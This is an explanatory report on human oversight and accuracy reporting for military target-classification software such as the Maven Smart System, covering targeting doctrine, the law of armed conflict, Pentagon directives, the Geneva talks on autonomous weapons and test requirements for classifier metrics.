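# Human oversight requirements and accuracy reporting for automated target classification

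## How classifiers are used to find targets, and where people check them

Automated target classification uses software to assign a detected object, person or site to a category such as military vehicle, civilian vehicle or combatant. Armed forces turned to it because their drones, satellites and listening posts collect far more data than analysts can review. Most of the best-known systems are decision-support systems, which propose, rank or label possible targets for people who then decide whether to attack. Human review is a person's check of the label before anyone acts on it, including the time and information that person has. People disagree about what this review amounts to in practice and whether a classifier that scores well in tests needs less of it.

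### Project Maven and the Maven Smart System

The most widely known of these systems come from Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, with Google as an early partner. Google withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over as the main contractor. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, distinguishes Maven from the Maven Smart System. Maven is the programme, and it includes image-recognition models that find and label objects in satellite pictures and drone video. The Maven Smart System is the software platform, built largely by Palantir, that displays the models' output alongside many other feeds (179 data sources at US Central Command in 2024).

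Maven's models came before the Smart System platform. According to Lawfare, early users added Maven's detections to whatever program they already used to watch drone footage, and a Palantir prototype for a dedicated display grew into the Smart System. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the US government, took charge of the imagery side in January 2023, according to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. Readers of accuracy claims need to distinguish the model from the platform, because an error rate applies to a model under particular conditions, whereas figures for users, speed or staff saved describe the platform.

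The screen shows a detected object inside a yellow box. In the same interface, a user can select the object, compare the aircraft or other weapons within reach by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result. Analysts are still responsible for validating the labels, a step CSIS describes as "quick and straightforward". CSIS also says the system speeds up decisions without loss of rigour, but gives no error rate to support this.

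Palantir later added large language models, the technology behind chatbots. These let an analyst question the system in plain English, and a former Maven technology chief told the journalist Katrina Manson that they can also find patterns over time in thousands of detections from the image models. An unnamed official credited them with a fivefold gain in targeting speed on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision, but the claim is hard to assess without knowing what the official measured. A wrong detection can now also reappear in a written summary, separated from the image that would show the reviewer the mistake. The language model may also be replaced, and its replacement would make its own errors and need its own tests. Anthropic's Claude filled this role until 2026, when the company and the Pentagon fell out over contract terms, including Anthropic's restriction on fully autonomous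 lethal weapons, and the Pentagon required its vendors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work.

### One truck, from detection to strike

Suppose a drone films a flat-bed truck loaded with steel pipe beside a warehouse, and a model labels the truck a rocket launcher. The targeting doctrine shared by all the US military services (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2018) sets out the stages that should come between such a detection and an attack.

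The analyst who validates the yellow box can catch the mistake most easily, with the footage open and other sensors available on the same map. If the label stands, intelligence staff open an electronic folder on the truck and begin target development, the doctrine's term for working out what the thing is, what it does for the enemy and what attacking it would achieve. The Joint Chiefs separate physical characteristics, such as shape, size and heat, from functional ones, and warn that the functional ones are "often difficult to discern". An image model uses only the physical characteristics, so during target development somebody ought to ask where the truck came from and what the warehouse stores.

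The next step is vetting, in which intelligence agencies examine the staff's description of the target and flag doubts. The Joint Chiefs make this step optional and reserve it for targets that the commander considers at high risk of mischaracterisation or possibly in both military and civilian use. Vetting every target would overwhelm the agencies and take attention away from the risky cases. The agencies' doubts do not bind the commander. Limiting vetting this way makes sense, but it only works if someone already suspects the label, and nobody has reason to request vetting for a truck that everyone takes for an ordinary launcher.

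A validation board then checks the candidate target against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. The legal duties at this stage apply to the target as the file describes it. If the file lists a load of pipe as a rocket launcher, a lawyer can apply every rule correctly and still clear an attack on the pipe.

Much the same goes for the estimate of collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and civilian objects. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3160.01B* (2015), the instruction on the subject, contains five basic questions:

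- Has the staff positively identified the target?
- Are there protected people or objects within range of the weapon's effects?
- Would another weapon or method reduce the damage?
- How many civilian casualties are likely?
- Would the harm be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and does a higher commander need to decide?

Only the first question concerns what the target is. The staff answer the rest as if that were settled, so they would not count the truck's driver, whom they presume to be part of a launcher crew, among the expected civilian casualties. The doctrine does forbid deciding cases with potential civilian harm "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process".

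Subordinate commands next nominate the validated target for a given period of operations, and the joint force commander approves, amends or rejects the combined list. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) note in *Beyond Targeting* that American air planners routinely handle hundreds of targets per cycle, and that staffs have mostly built the list in spreadsheets and slides that become inconsistent with one another. They argue that software could make this work safer, because copying errors can kill civilians or friendly troops. But a commander reviewing a list that long is weighing priorities and is unlikely to recheck what one truck is carrying.

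Whoever fires has the last chance to catch a mistake before the strike. Doctrine requires combat identification before and throughout the attack, meaning a characterisation of the object accurate enough to support the decision to engage. Damage assessment afterwards may reveal the pipes, but too late to save the driver. Many people have handled the case by then, but mainly the analyst, the target developers and the crew looked at the truck itself, while everyone else worked from a description.

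### How much time the checks get

All this assumes deliberate targeting, in which staff know of the target in advance and plan for it. The notional American air cycle takes 72 hours, about 24 of them for developing and nominating targets. If the truck starts to move, staff switch to dynamic targeting, which compresses the stages into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Positive identification is part of the "fix" step, and validation against law and orders is part of the "target" step. The Joint Chiefs ask for the same general standard of care but accept that staff may know less about such a target before the strike. When one aircraft carries both the sensor and the weapon, finding and fixing can happen almost at once, and the approval process that follows is much shorter.

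Maven speeds up both routes. Using the Smart System, about 20 people in the army's XVIII Airborne Corps matched the performance of a 2003 targeting cell of more than 2,000. Breaking Defense (2025) quotes Frank Whitworth, the director of the geospatial agency, on an exercise in which one targeting cell cut the time from sensing to engagement from hours to minutes. Whitworth also said the army wants units to make 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss targets. That is one decision every 3.6 seconds, or 72 seconds per decision for each person if a cell of 20 shared them evenly and did nothing else. None of these figures measures whether the decisions were right.

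The system has since spread well beyond a single corps. It had about 20,000 users in May 2025 and more than 100,000 by September 2026, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the system has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems.

Maven's largest known use so far is the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, when American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with its help. The targets came from a list that Central Command had kept for a long time, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, so the figure does not mean that people reviewed 1,000 new labels in a day. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, spoke of "months and in some cases years of deliberate planning", as quoted in New Kerala's *US Reveals Epic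 Fury*. In later weeks the pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. CSIS suggests that the supply of new targets slowed as the original list ran out, because staff had to identify and validate each addition. The White House's count, cited in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, passed 13,000 targets in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed, Al-Monitor (2026) reported in April, so outsiders had no count of its errors.

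### Objects, people and sites

The truck is an example of labelling objects in images, the simplest of three tasks that public debate tends to conflate. It is the simplest because the label can be checked, since a better picture can usually show whether the vehicle is a launcher.

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes Lavender, an Israeli system for scoring people that is known mainly from journalists' interviews with intelligence analysts. It combines phone and messaging records, social media connections and frequent changes of address into a risk score for each person, ranks people by the score, and flags the highest for possible lethal action. It can mislabel a civilian whose habits resemble a fighter's, such as someone who has changed address often to escape bombardment. To catch this error, a reviewer would have to go back to the records and consider what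 else could explain them. A clearer photograph would not help much, since the person would look the same either way. People may also disagree about who counts as a combatant, in which case there is no agreed answer to check the score against.

Lists of fixed sites include buildings, bridges, tunnels and power stations. Software can propose entries, and Israel's Gospel system does so using drone footage, intercepted communications and surveillance data. Many entries, however, are just database records. The American no-strike list, which names places that forces must not attack, starts as a query for certain category codes, including 43410 for hospitals and 49610 for primary and secondary schools. Officers can then add, remove or recode entries, and the Joint Chiefs require frequent and routine reviews.

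Errors on such lists often come from outdated entries. A label can be correct when someone enters it and wrong five years later, even though the building looks much the same from above. According to media reports that Al-Monitor cites, the targets struck on the first day of the Iran war included a school in a building that had belonged to a military complex. The bombing of the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School in Minab killed more than 170 people, most of them pupils, and the Arms Control Association notes press reports that an investigation still under way had found the United States responsible. An outdated record can lead to such a strike even if no classifier makes a mistake, and a more accurate image model would not by itself correct the record.

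### Decision support and autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. By contrast, the Maven Smart System can send target data and fire orders straight to artillery units, but only after a person approves. Wood and colleagues object to grouping both as "military AI", because criticisms of one often don't apply to the other. They worry that people using a system that nominates targets will let it make judgements they are supposed to make themselves. For a weapon that picks its own target within narrow limits, such as a missile that homes on radars, the concern is mostly whether it works reliably and predictably.

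The difference also affects when people check the targeting. For an autonomous weapon, they do so before launch, when they choose the area, the time and the type of target. After that, the result depends on how well the classifier performs. Wood and colleagues give the example of South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile, whose maker advertises training on more than 800,000 image frames, which they calculate is less than ten hours of footage. With a decision-support system, a person still has to approve a strike after the classifier labels a target, but the value of this check depends on how carefully that person reviews the label. If they accept every yellow box within seconds, the classifier is in effect choosing the targets, whatever the system's official category. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point therefore argues that army doctrine should specify the decision points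 at which human intervention is compulsory.

### Counting right and wrong labels

Testers evaluate a classifier by running it on cases whose true category they know and sorting the results into a table called a confusion matrix. The invented numbers below describe a test on 1,000 vehicles, 100 of them military.

| | Flagged as military | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Really military (100)** | 80 true positives | 20 false negatives |
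| **Really civilian (900)** | 45 false positives | 855 true negatives |

A false positive is a civilian vehicle that the classifier flags as a target, and a false negative is a military vehicle that it misses. Three measures follow:

- Precision is the share of flagged vehicles that really are military: 80 out of 125, or 64 per cent.
- Recall is the share of the military vehicles that the classifier flags: 80 out of 100, or 80 per cent.
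- Aggregate accuracy is the share of all cases, with every category pooled, that it labels correctly: 935 out of 1,000, or 93.5 per cent.

A classifier that is correct more than 90% of the time can still be wrong about more than a third of the vehicles it flags as targets.

These figures also depend on the decision threshold. Most classifiers give each object a score, and the software flags objects that score above the threshold. Suppose engineers raise it, and the classifier now flags only 60 of the military vehicles and 9 of the civilian ones. Precision rises to 87 per cent, recall falls to 60, and aggregate accuracy barely changes, at 95.1. Whoever sets the threshold trades danger to civilians against the danger of leaving enemy weapons in place, before any reviewer sees the results. Reviewers who check the yellow boxes can catch false positives but not false negatives, because the software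 draws no box around a launcher it missed. For a no-strike list, the roles of the two errors reverse, because the list is meant to identify protected sites, so a hospital that nobody entered is a false negative.

Aggregate accuracy is the easiest of these numbers to quote, but it doesn't show which people or objects the software misclassifies. The 45 civilian vehicles in the table might be a mix of cars and vans, or they might include nearly every ambulance in the test, and the accuracy would be 93.5 per cent in both cases. If the software is right 95 times in 100, may a military use fewer reviewers, give them less time per label, or require full review only where the software reports low confidence? And what should it do when the errors fall mainly on certain kinds of person or object?

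## What law and policy require of human judgment

The law of armed conflict places duties on the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks, and they keep those duties whether a label comes from an analyst or software. It has no rules written for classifiers. National policies and the talks in Geneva add requirements, but many of these apply only to autonomous weapons.

### Verifying a target and treating doubt

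Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains the main rules. Four of its articles bear on classification:

- Article 57 obliges those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. They must also take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military.
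- Under Article 50, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one.
- Article 52 defines a military objective as an object that contributes effectively to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage. If there is doubt whether a normally civilian object, such as a house or school, is in military use, the attacker must presume that it is not.
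- Article 36 obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

Article 57 is the important rule for the truck loaded with pipe. An analyst with a second sensor available and a minute to spare could feasibly look again, and so probably has to. The presumption about objects protects the driver less well, because it covers doubt about how someone is using a civilian object, and staff who mistake the truck for a launcher don't think it is a civilian object. Both presumptions also apply only when someone has a doubt, which a confident label may prevent.

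Article 52 also limits what an image model can determine. A tank is a military objective by nature, and a camera can often identify one. A bus becomes a military objective only through its use, purpose or location. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the Geneva Conventions, considers autonomous weapon attacks on such objects much riskier than attacks on objects that are military by nature. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to civilian use. Its legal status would change twice, even though "bus" would remain the correct label throughout.

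More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, including Britain, China, Russia and Ukraine. The United States, Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan and Turkey have not, so it did not bind either side as treaty law in the American war with Iran. Customary law, which arises from the general practice of states, imposes many of the same duties on states that have not joined. The ICRC's 2005 study of customary law lists the duty to verify targets as a rule that applies in every armed conflict, and the United States accepts that it must take feasible precautions.

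States agree less about what to do when a person's civilian status is in doubt. Britain and France joined the Protocol with declarations that the presumption of civilian status does not override a commander's duty to keep troops safe, and Britain limited the presumption to cases of "substantial doubt". Israel's Supreme Court ruled in its 2006 judgment on targeted killings that the army must meet a heavy burden of proof before attacking a civilian for taking part in hostilities, and must verify carefully where doubt exists.

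Until July 2023, the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, its legal guide for the armed forces, denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. The revised manual requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. An attacker with no information about a person can therefore no longer treat that person as a target. The change protects people less when the information is mixed, because "indicates" sets no level of confidence. A classifier's label counts as information, and the manual leaves commanders to decide how much weight to give it.

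### Putting a number on "feasible" and "reasonable certainty"

No treaty, international court or published American rule has set a numerical threshold for either phrase. Britain's declaration defines feasible as "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances of the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal called the duty "high but not absolute". The committee expected commanders to set up an effective system for gathering intelligence and to use the available technical means to identify targets.

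The same committee came close to accepting an argument from averages in its 2000 report. It reasoned that if precautions work in a very high percentage of cases, a small number of failures does not necessarily make them inadequate in general. A military could cite this to defend a classifier that is right 95 times in 100. But the committee was discussing how to judge a system of precautions, and Article 57 also applies to each attack separately. Its remark also does not address error concentration, in which mistakes fall mainly on certain categories, places or conditions.

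"Reasonable certainty" comes from American rules of engagement. A card issued to troops in Iraq in 2003 defined positive identification as "a reasonable certainty that the proposed target is a legitimate military target". President Obama's 2013 guidance for strikes outside areas of active hostilities required "near certainty" that the intended target was present. Near certainty is evidently stricter, but neither document gives a percentage, and both are policies that a later government can tighten or relax. The UN tribunal also gave no figure in its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić. It asked whether someone in the attacker's position, with the same information, could reasonably believe that the target was a combatant.

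Military planners quantify expected harm. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians needed approval from Washington. Like any collateral damage estimate, that figure is based on the assumption that the target has been identified correctly.

There are good reasons not to require a fixed level of certainty before an attack. The legal scholars Michael Schmitt and Michael Schauss argue in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (2019) that the certainty an attacker needs should depend on the circumstances, including what the attack would gain and whom it might harm. On that view, a 95 per cent rule could be too strict for a launcher about to fire on a city and too lax for a vehicle that may be an ambulance. Without a fixed figure, however, outsiders can rarely show that a commander was not certain enough. Classifiers also introduce a number through their decision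 threshold. If engineers set that threshold without a legal adviser, they in effect decide how much doubt is acceptable.

The feasibility of a check also depends on the time available. An enemy attack may leave a crew only seconds to decide, whereas a targeting cell with 72 seconds per decision is short of time because its own commanders chose the pace. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that concern from a September hearing in Washington. A commander can hardly call a check infeasible merely because the plan left no time for it, but no rule sets a minimum time for checks.

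### Legal review before first use

The review under Article 36 takes place before a weapon enters service. The United States is not bound by that article but has required legal reviews of its weapons as a matter of policy since 1974. For a weapon with a built-in classifier, the reviewing lawyer needs to know whether the weapon can distinguish lawful targets in the conditions where the force expects to use it, which average accuracy on easy test images would not show.

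It is less clear whether software that only proposes targets needs such a review. A program that ranks people for attack is less obviously a weapon than a missile, but unlike a map display, it could count as a "means or method of warfare" because it shapes how a force fights. Retraining also complicates review, because an updated model may make different mistakes from the one the lawyers examined, even if its overall accuracy has improved.

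### Directive 3000.09

The best-known national policy is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. Weapons it covers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the original directive aimed to minimise failures from human error, faulty code or enemy hacking that could lead to unintended engagements. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the revision, called it "not a major policy change" and stressed that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon.

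The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the United States explained that there is "not a fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment." A commander can exercise judgment before activating the weapon, without a person approving each shot. For example, a ship's crew may have no time to approve each shot at an incoming missile, but the captain can decide when to switch the defensive gun to automatic. This flexibility lets the standard work for very different weapons but makes it hard to enforce. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the phrase has lacked a clear definition, and Human Rights Watch (2023) judged the revised directive an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks.

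The directive is more specific about engineering and approval. Developers must verify the software and test the weapon in realistic conditions, against an adversary who adapts. The weapon must operate within the time and area its commander intended, and stop or get further input if it can't. Operators need training and an interface they can readily understand. Senior officials must also approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, with exceptions such as supervised systems that defend ships and bases. The directive sets no maximum error rate and no minimum time for a person to look at a target.

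The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons also covers semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. A semi-autonomous weapon may identify possible targets, cue them to its operator and rank them by priority, so the directive applies to an armed drone with a built-in classifier even if a person makes every decision to fire. It does not apply to systems that are not weapon systems, and this excludes most decision-support software. The same image model could therefore be subject to the directive inside an armed drone but exempt on an analyst's screen, although an object it marks on that screen may be struck by any aircraft within reach. Decision-support software is still subject to the law of armed conflict and to general Pentagon policy on AI, such as the ethical principles of 2020, but the directive's standard of human judgment was not written for it.

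CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for closing this gap by treating the software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring much more targeting software under the directive's testing rules. It could also overload the approval process if every analyst tool that contributes to a strike had to go through it.

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. In July Just Security, a law and policy site, described the update as pending and called for tighter definitions instead of a complete rewrite. The deadline passed on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it.

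### What Congress has enacted and proposed

Congress has so far mostly required the Pentagon to keep it informed. The defence act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees of changes to the directive, and the act for 2025 requires regular reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft for fiscal year 2027, completed on 10 June 2026, would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and specify some of what the phrase requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon's operational test office would check performance in realistic conditions, although the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

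The committee also wants a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Combined with the targeting records, this could help officials see whether errors in the field are more common for particular kinds of vehicle or person, as long as reviewers report the labels they reject as well as the strikes that go wrong. The draft would not tie the amount of review to those errors. It also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. As a committee text, it needed the approval of both chambers and the president to become law.

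### Britain, NATO and other frameworks

Britain's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), is broader than the American directive because it covers AI across the Ministry of Defence, including software that is not part of a weapon. It makes named senior officers responsible for the safe and ethical use of AI. For weapons that identify, select and attack targets, British policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement". As with "appropriate" in the American directive, the amount required must be decided case by case.

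NATO's six principles of 2021 also apply to military AI in general. They call for human responsibility, traceable decisions, steps to reduce bias, and testing within "explicit, well-defined use cases". The last requirement matters for accuracy claims because an accuracy score measured on desert footage would not support using the same model in a city. The alliance bought its own version of the Maven Smart System in 2025, so the principles now apply to software much like the American platform.

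The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. The declaration is not legally binding. It calls for rigorous testing throughout a system's life and for training that guards against automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. It covers decision-support systems as well as weapons, but each state judges whether its own testing is good enough.

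The most detailed rules on accuracy are in the European Union's AI Act, which does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. For high-risk civilian systems, the Act requires developers to declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use and, where appropriate, performance on specific groups of people. When a remote biometric system identifies someone, two qualified people must generally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it, however accurate the system is. The Act shows that legislators can impose such duties, though a military version would have to deal with secrecy and with enemies who change their appearance to fool the classifier.

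The ICRC holds that decision-support systems may inform the judgments the law requires of people but must not replace those judgments. It has not called for a ban on these systems. It wants firm limits on autonomous weapons, with a ban on those that target people and the rest restricted to objects that are military by nature, where a classifier is more likely to get the legal category right as well as the physical one.

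### The Geneva talks

States have discussed such limits for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties make decisions by consensus. Its Group of Governmental Experts adopted a report on 4 September 2026 with elements for a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS. The report defines these systems as combinations of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

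The definition excludes ordinary decision support, in which a person approves the strike, but its full scope is unclear. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", whereas the adopted wording only requires them to operate together. Read literally, the adopted wording could include a networked sensor or analysis program merely because the program can supply data to an autonomous weapon. States party to Additional Protocol I might then have to review that program under Article 36, and it is uncertain whether the negotiators intended this.

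The drafts contained more about reliability than the final report. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS asked states to test weapons in realistic simulations, to review changes that significantly affect target identification, and to reduce automation bias and bias in data sets, but it set no accuracy threshold. According to the ICRC, the July 2026 draft went further and required the identification, selection and engagement functions to be "adequately predictable and reliable". The ICRC urged states to keep this provision.

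The adopted report no longer contains the words predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, according to *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean news weekly 한겨레21. The duty to review changes that affect target identification was also removed. Russia, India and Israel had objected that terms such as traceability were unclear. Turkey argued that nobody can realistically demand absolute predictability from a learning system, and Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for that. Italy defended traceability and explainability partly because they help the people responsible to find potential bias.

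The text also lost a ban on using an autonomous weapon whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. Israel argued that the law requires a reasonable effort to assess expected harm from the information available, but does not require users to foresee the weapon's effects. The United States considered the clause redundant because another provision already required compliance with international law. Austria was puzzled because the clause had long been in the text without objection. If the American reading is right, the deletion doesn't change existing law, but it removes a sentence that would have obliged users to know how their weapon behaves before they activate it.

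The objection about unclear terms has some merit. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog, *Liivoja on Predictability in the Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the legal scholar Rain Liivoja finds that predictability is open-ended and its criteria are hard to set in advance. Liivoja concludes that a future instrument should specify what predictability requires in substance. For a classifier, that could mean stating which errors matter and under which operating conditions to measure them.

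In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch regretted that the report did not reflect all the progress made but considered it a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the parties to the November review conference could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban. Jurist attributes this to American and Russian opposition in *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). On 21 November the parties did agree to start developing rules. Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have yet to decide whether it will be binding, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, a November 2026 article in The Science Diplomat.

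### Whether accuracy changes the amount of review

None of these instruments ties the amount of human review to a classifier's measured accuracy. If a force halves its reviewers because a model scored 95 per cent, it breaks no numerical rule, but no rule permits the cut either. The force's commanders must still do everything feasible to verify each target.

A classifier's performance can still affect what that duty involves. If it detects things that tired analysts miss, the duty to use available technical means is a reason to run it, although that alone does not justify dropping the human check. Commanders can also use test results to judge how much doubt a label leaves, as long as the results include precision as well as aggregate accuracy.

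Accuracy figures broken down by category make the duty to take feasible precautions more specific. If testers find that a model often flags ambulances as military trucks, a commander who knows this has reason to doubt any flag on a vehicle of that shape, and checking the target again is an obvious feasible precaution. The commander could not learn about this error from the model's average accuracy alone.

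## What test manuals require to be measured and reported

A commander can allow for a model's tendency to flag ambulances only if testers have looked for that error and reported it. The Pentagon's public testing rules cover two stages. Developmental testing helps engineers find faults while they are still building a system. Operational testing comes later, when ordinary users operate the system under realistic conditions. A binding manual governs operational tests, and two guidebooks from 2025 give advice on developmental ones.

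### Manual 5000.101

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) took effect on 9 December 2024 and is broader than the directive on autonomous weapons. It applies to any software or tool that works wholly or partly through AI, provided the Pentagon obtains it through one of its acquisition routes. Maven's image models appear to qualify. Defense Daily's *Project Maven Transitions to Program of Record* (2023) reports that NGA put Maven on the software acquisition route and made it a programme of record, which gives it a formal place in the Pentagon's plans and budget.

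The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) until test procedures for them mature, so it does not cover the language models that summarise Maven's detections.

The manual defines accuracy as the percentage of correct predictions or classifications that a model makes "over a specific dataset". This aggregate accuracy depends on the dataset as much as on the model, since easy cases raise it. Testers also have to decide what counts as a case. This is simple with 1,000 labelled vehicles, but a model searching a satellite image also correctly ignores large areas of empty ground, which have no natural unit to count. Precision and recall avoid this problem because neither uses true negatives. Every test strategy must include metrics "such as accuracy, precision, and recall" and explain how testers will derive further measures to suit the mission.

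The manual sets no minimum score for any of these measures. Developers retrain the model until it reaches the performance required for that system. A single minimum would make little sense for both a ship's missile defences and a model that counts parked trucks in satellite images. But a programme could follow the manual fully and still field a classifier with 60 per cent precision if its own requirements allowed that.

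The manual does not require results by category either. It requires testers to examine bias, to gather evidence of how the system performs across the full range of expected conditions, and to assess it against the Pentagon's principle that AI should be equitable, meaning fair and unbiased. A conscientious tester could take any of these requirements as a reason to report the error rate for ambulances, but a tester who reported a single error rate for each type of terrain, pooled across all categories, would also comply.

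### Keeping test data away from developers

The manual is stricter about data than about scores. It distinguishes four kinds of dataset:

- Developers teach the model with the training set, and nobody may use it to judge operational performance.
- They use the validation set, which comes from the same population of examples, to adjust the model's settings.
- The test set measures the finished model. Developers and testers share it, and it may also come from the same population as the training data.
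- The independent test set has no examples in common with the other three, and testers withhold it from the developers. It must represent operational conditions and include unfamiliar examples as well as familiar ones.

If the developers of a vehicle classifier know that the test contains flat-bed trucks loaded with pipe, they can add similar pictures to the training data until the model handles those trucks, without making it any better at telling scaffolding from a launcher. The independent set guards against this, and the manual requires each programme to appoint a trusted agent to help develop and maintain the test data. A company can calculate scores only on the three sets it has seen, so readers need to know which of them an advertised accuracy figure comes from.

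The independent set may consist entirely of synthetic data, such as computer-generated images, which is a weakness. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains why training on synthetic data is risky. A model learns whatever patterns help it predict the answer, and developers and users usually don't know in advance which patterns those will be. If the simulated images lack one of them, the model may fail on real images. The same gap could make a synthetic test too easy.

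Testers also need access to the model. According to the guidebook, the government sometimes cannot query a model separately from the system around it, which makes it harder to find out why the system fails. The manual directs test organisations to help programme managers include access to models and training data in contracts. Under the manual, test organisations should also consider the effects of compressing a model to run on smaller hardware. A model that did well on a server may make different mistakes once compressed to run on a drone.

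### Model cards

Test strategies must also include model cards, short documents that describe what a model is for, how testers evaluated it and where it falls short. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed them in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), a paper about civilian AI. They wanted developers to report performance under varied conditions and separately for different groups of people, so that a good overall score could not hide a poor one for any group.

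The manual's definition closely follows the wording of that paper's abstract but omits the groups, leaving only evaluation "in a variety of conditions" relevant to the intended use. The Pentagon may have cut the examples simply because demographic groups seemed out of place in a manual that also covers sonar and radar, but the cut removed the part of the idea that would have applied most directly to ambulances, buses and farm vehicles.

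### Average and worst-case performance

A single score can be misleading even when the test data are sound. According to the Department of Defense's AI guidebook, published in February 2025, average performance often describes AI-enabled systems poorly, and those that use machine learning will typically need their average and worst-case performance characterised separately.

One reason is brittleness, which means that a very small change in the input can produce a sharply different output. A model that labels a truck correctly in one frame of video may label it a launcher in the next. Brittleness also makes failures hard to reproduce, because testers may be unable to recreate the exact image.

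The other reason is that the performance of these models often does not decline gradually as conditions approach a limit. An aircraft usually handles a little worse as it nears its maximum altitude, and where its behaviour changes abruptly, as it does near the speed of sound, engineers can predict the change from physics. Machine learning mostly lacks such a theory. Failures may be scattered through the ordinary range of conditions rather than concentrated at the extremes, where testers would normally look for them.

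This undermines design of experiments, a standard way of planning tests. Testers choose a limited number of combinations of conditions, perhaps two altitudes in clear air and in haze, and use the results to estimate performance in between. That works if performance changes gradually, but a classifier could pass at 500 and 5,000 metres and still fail at 2,000 metres in light haze. The guidebook warns that such methods overestimate how predictable these systems are.

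The guidebook recommends adversarial searches to find the worst cases, with testers using each result to choose the next trial. A search can take thousands of trials, so it usually needs a simulator, which may lack the detail that causes the model's errors in the field. Failures may exist even if a search finds none. Searches can also find failures too contrived to occur in a war, so testers still have to judge which ones matter.

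Engineers can sometimes improve a model's worst-case performance by accepting lower average accuracy. A buyer who compares models only by average accuracy would then tend to pick the wrong one for a task in which rare errors kill people.

### Choosing metrics for a classifier

The guidebook's section on classifiers shows the weakness of accuracy with the example of a program that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack, which would be right 99.99999 per cent of the time but useless. Precision and recall are also incomplete measures because they ignore true negatives, and correctly leaving civilian vehicles alone may be a large part of what the user wants from the software.

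Developers often combine precision and recall into one number, such as the F1 score, which is their harmonic mean. The guidebook criticises this because it treats the two as equally important, whereas most decision-makers would not. In the vehicle test from the first section, the F1 score is 71 per cent at both thresholds, although the lower threshold flags 45 civilian vehicles for review as possible targets and the higher one flags 9. According to the guidebook, testers should find out how much users value precision relative to recall, and check that developers trained and assessed the model to match.

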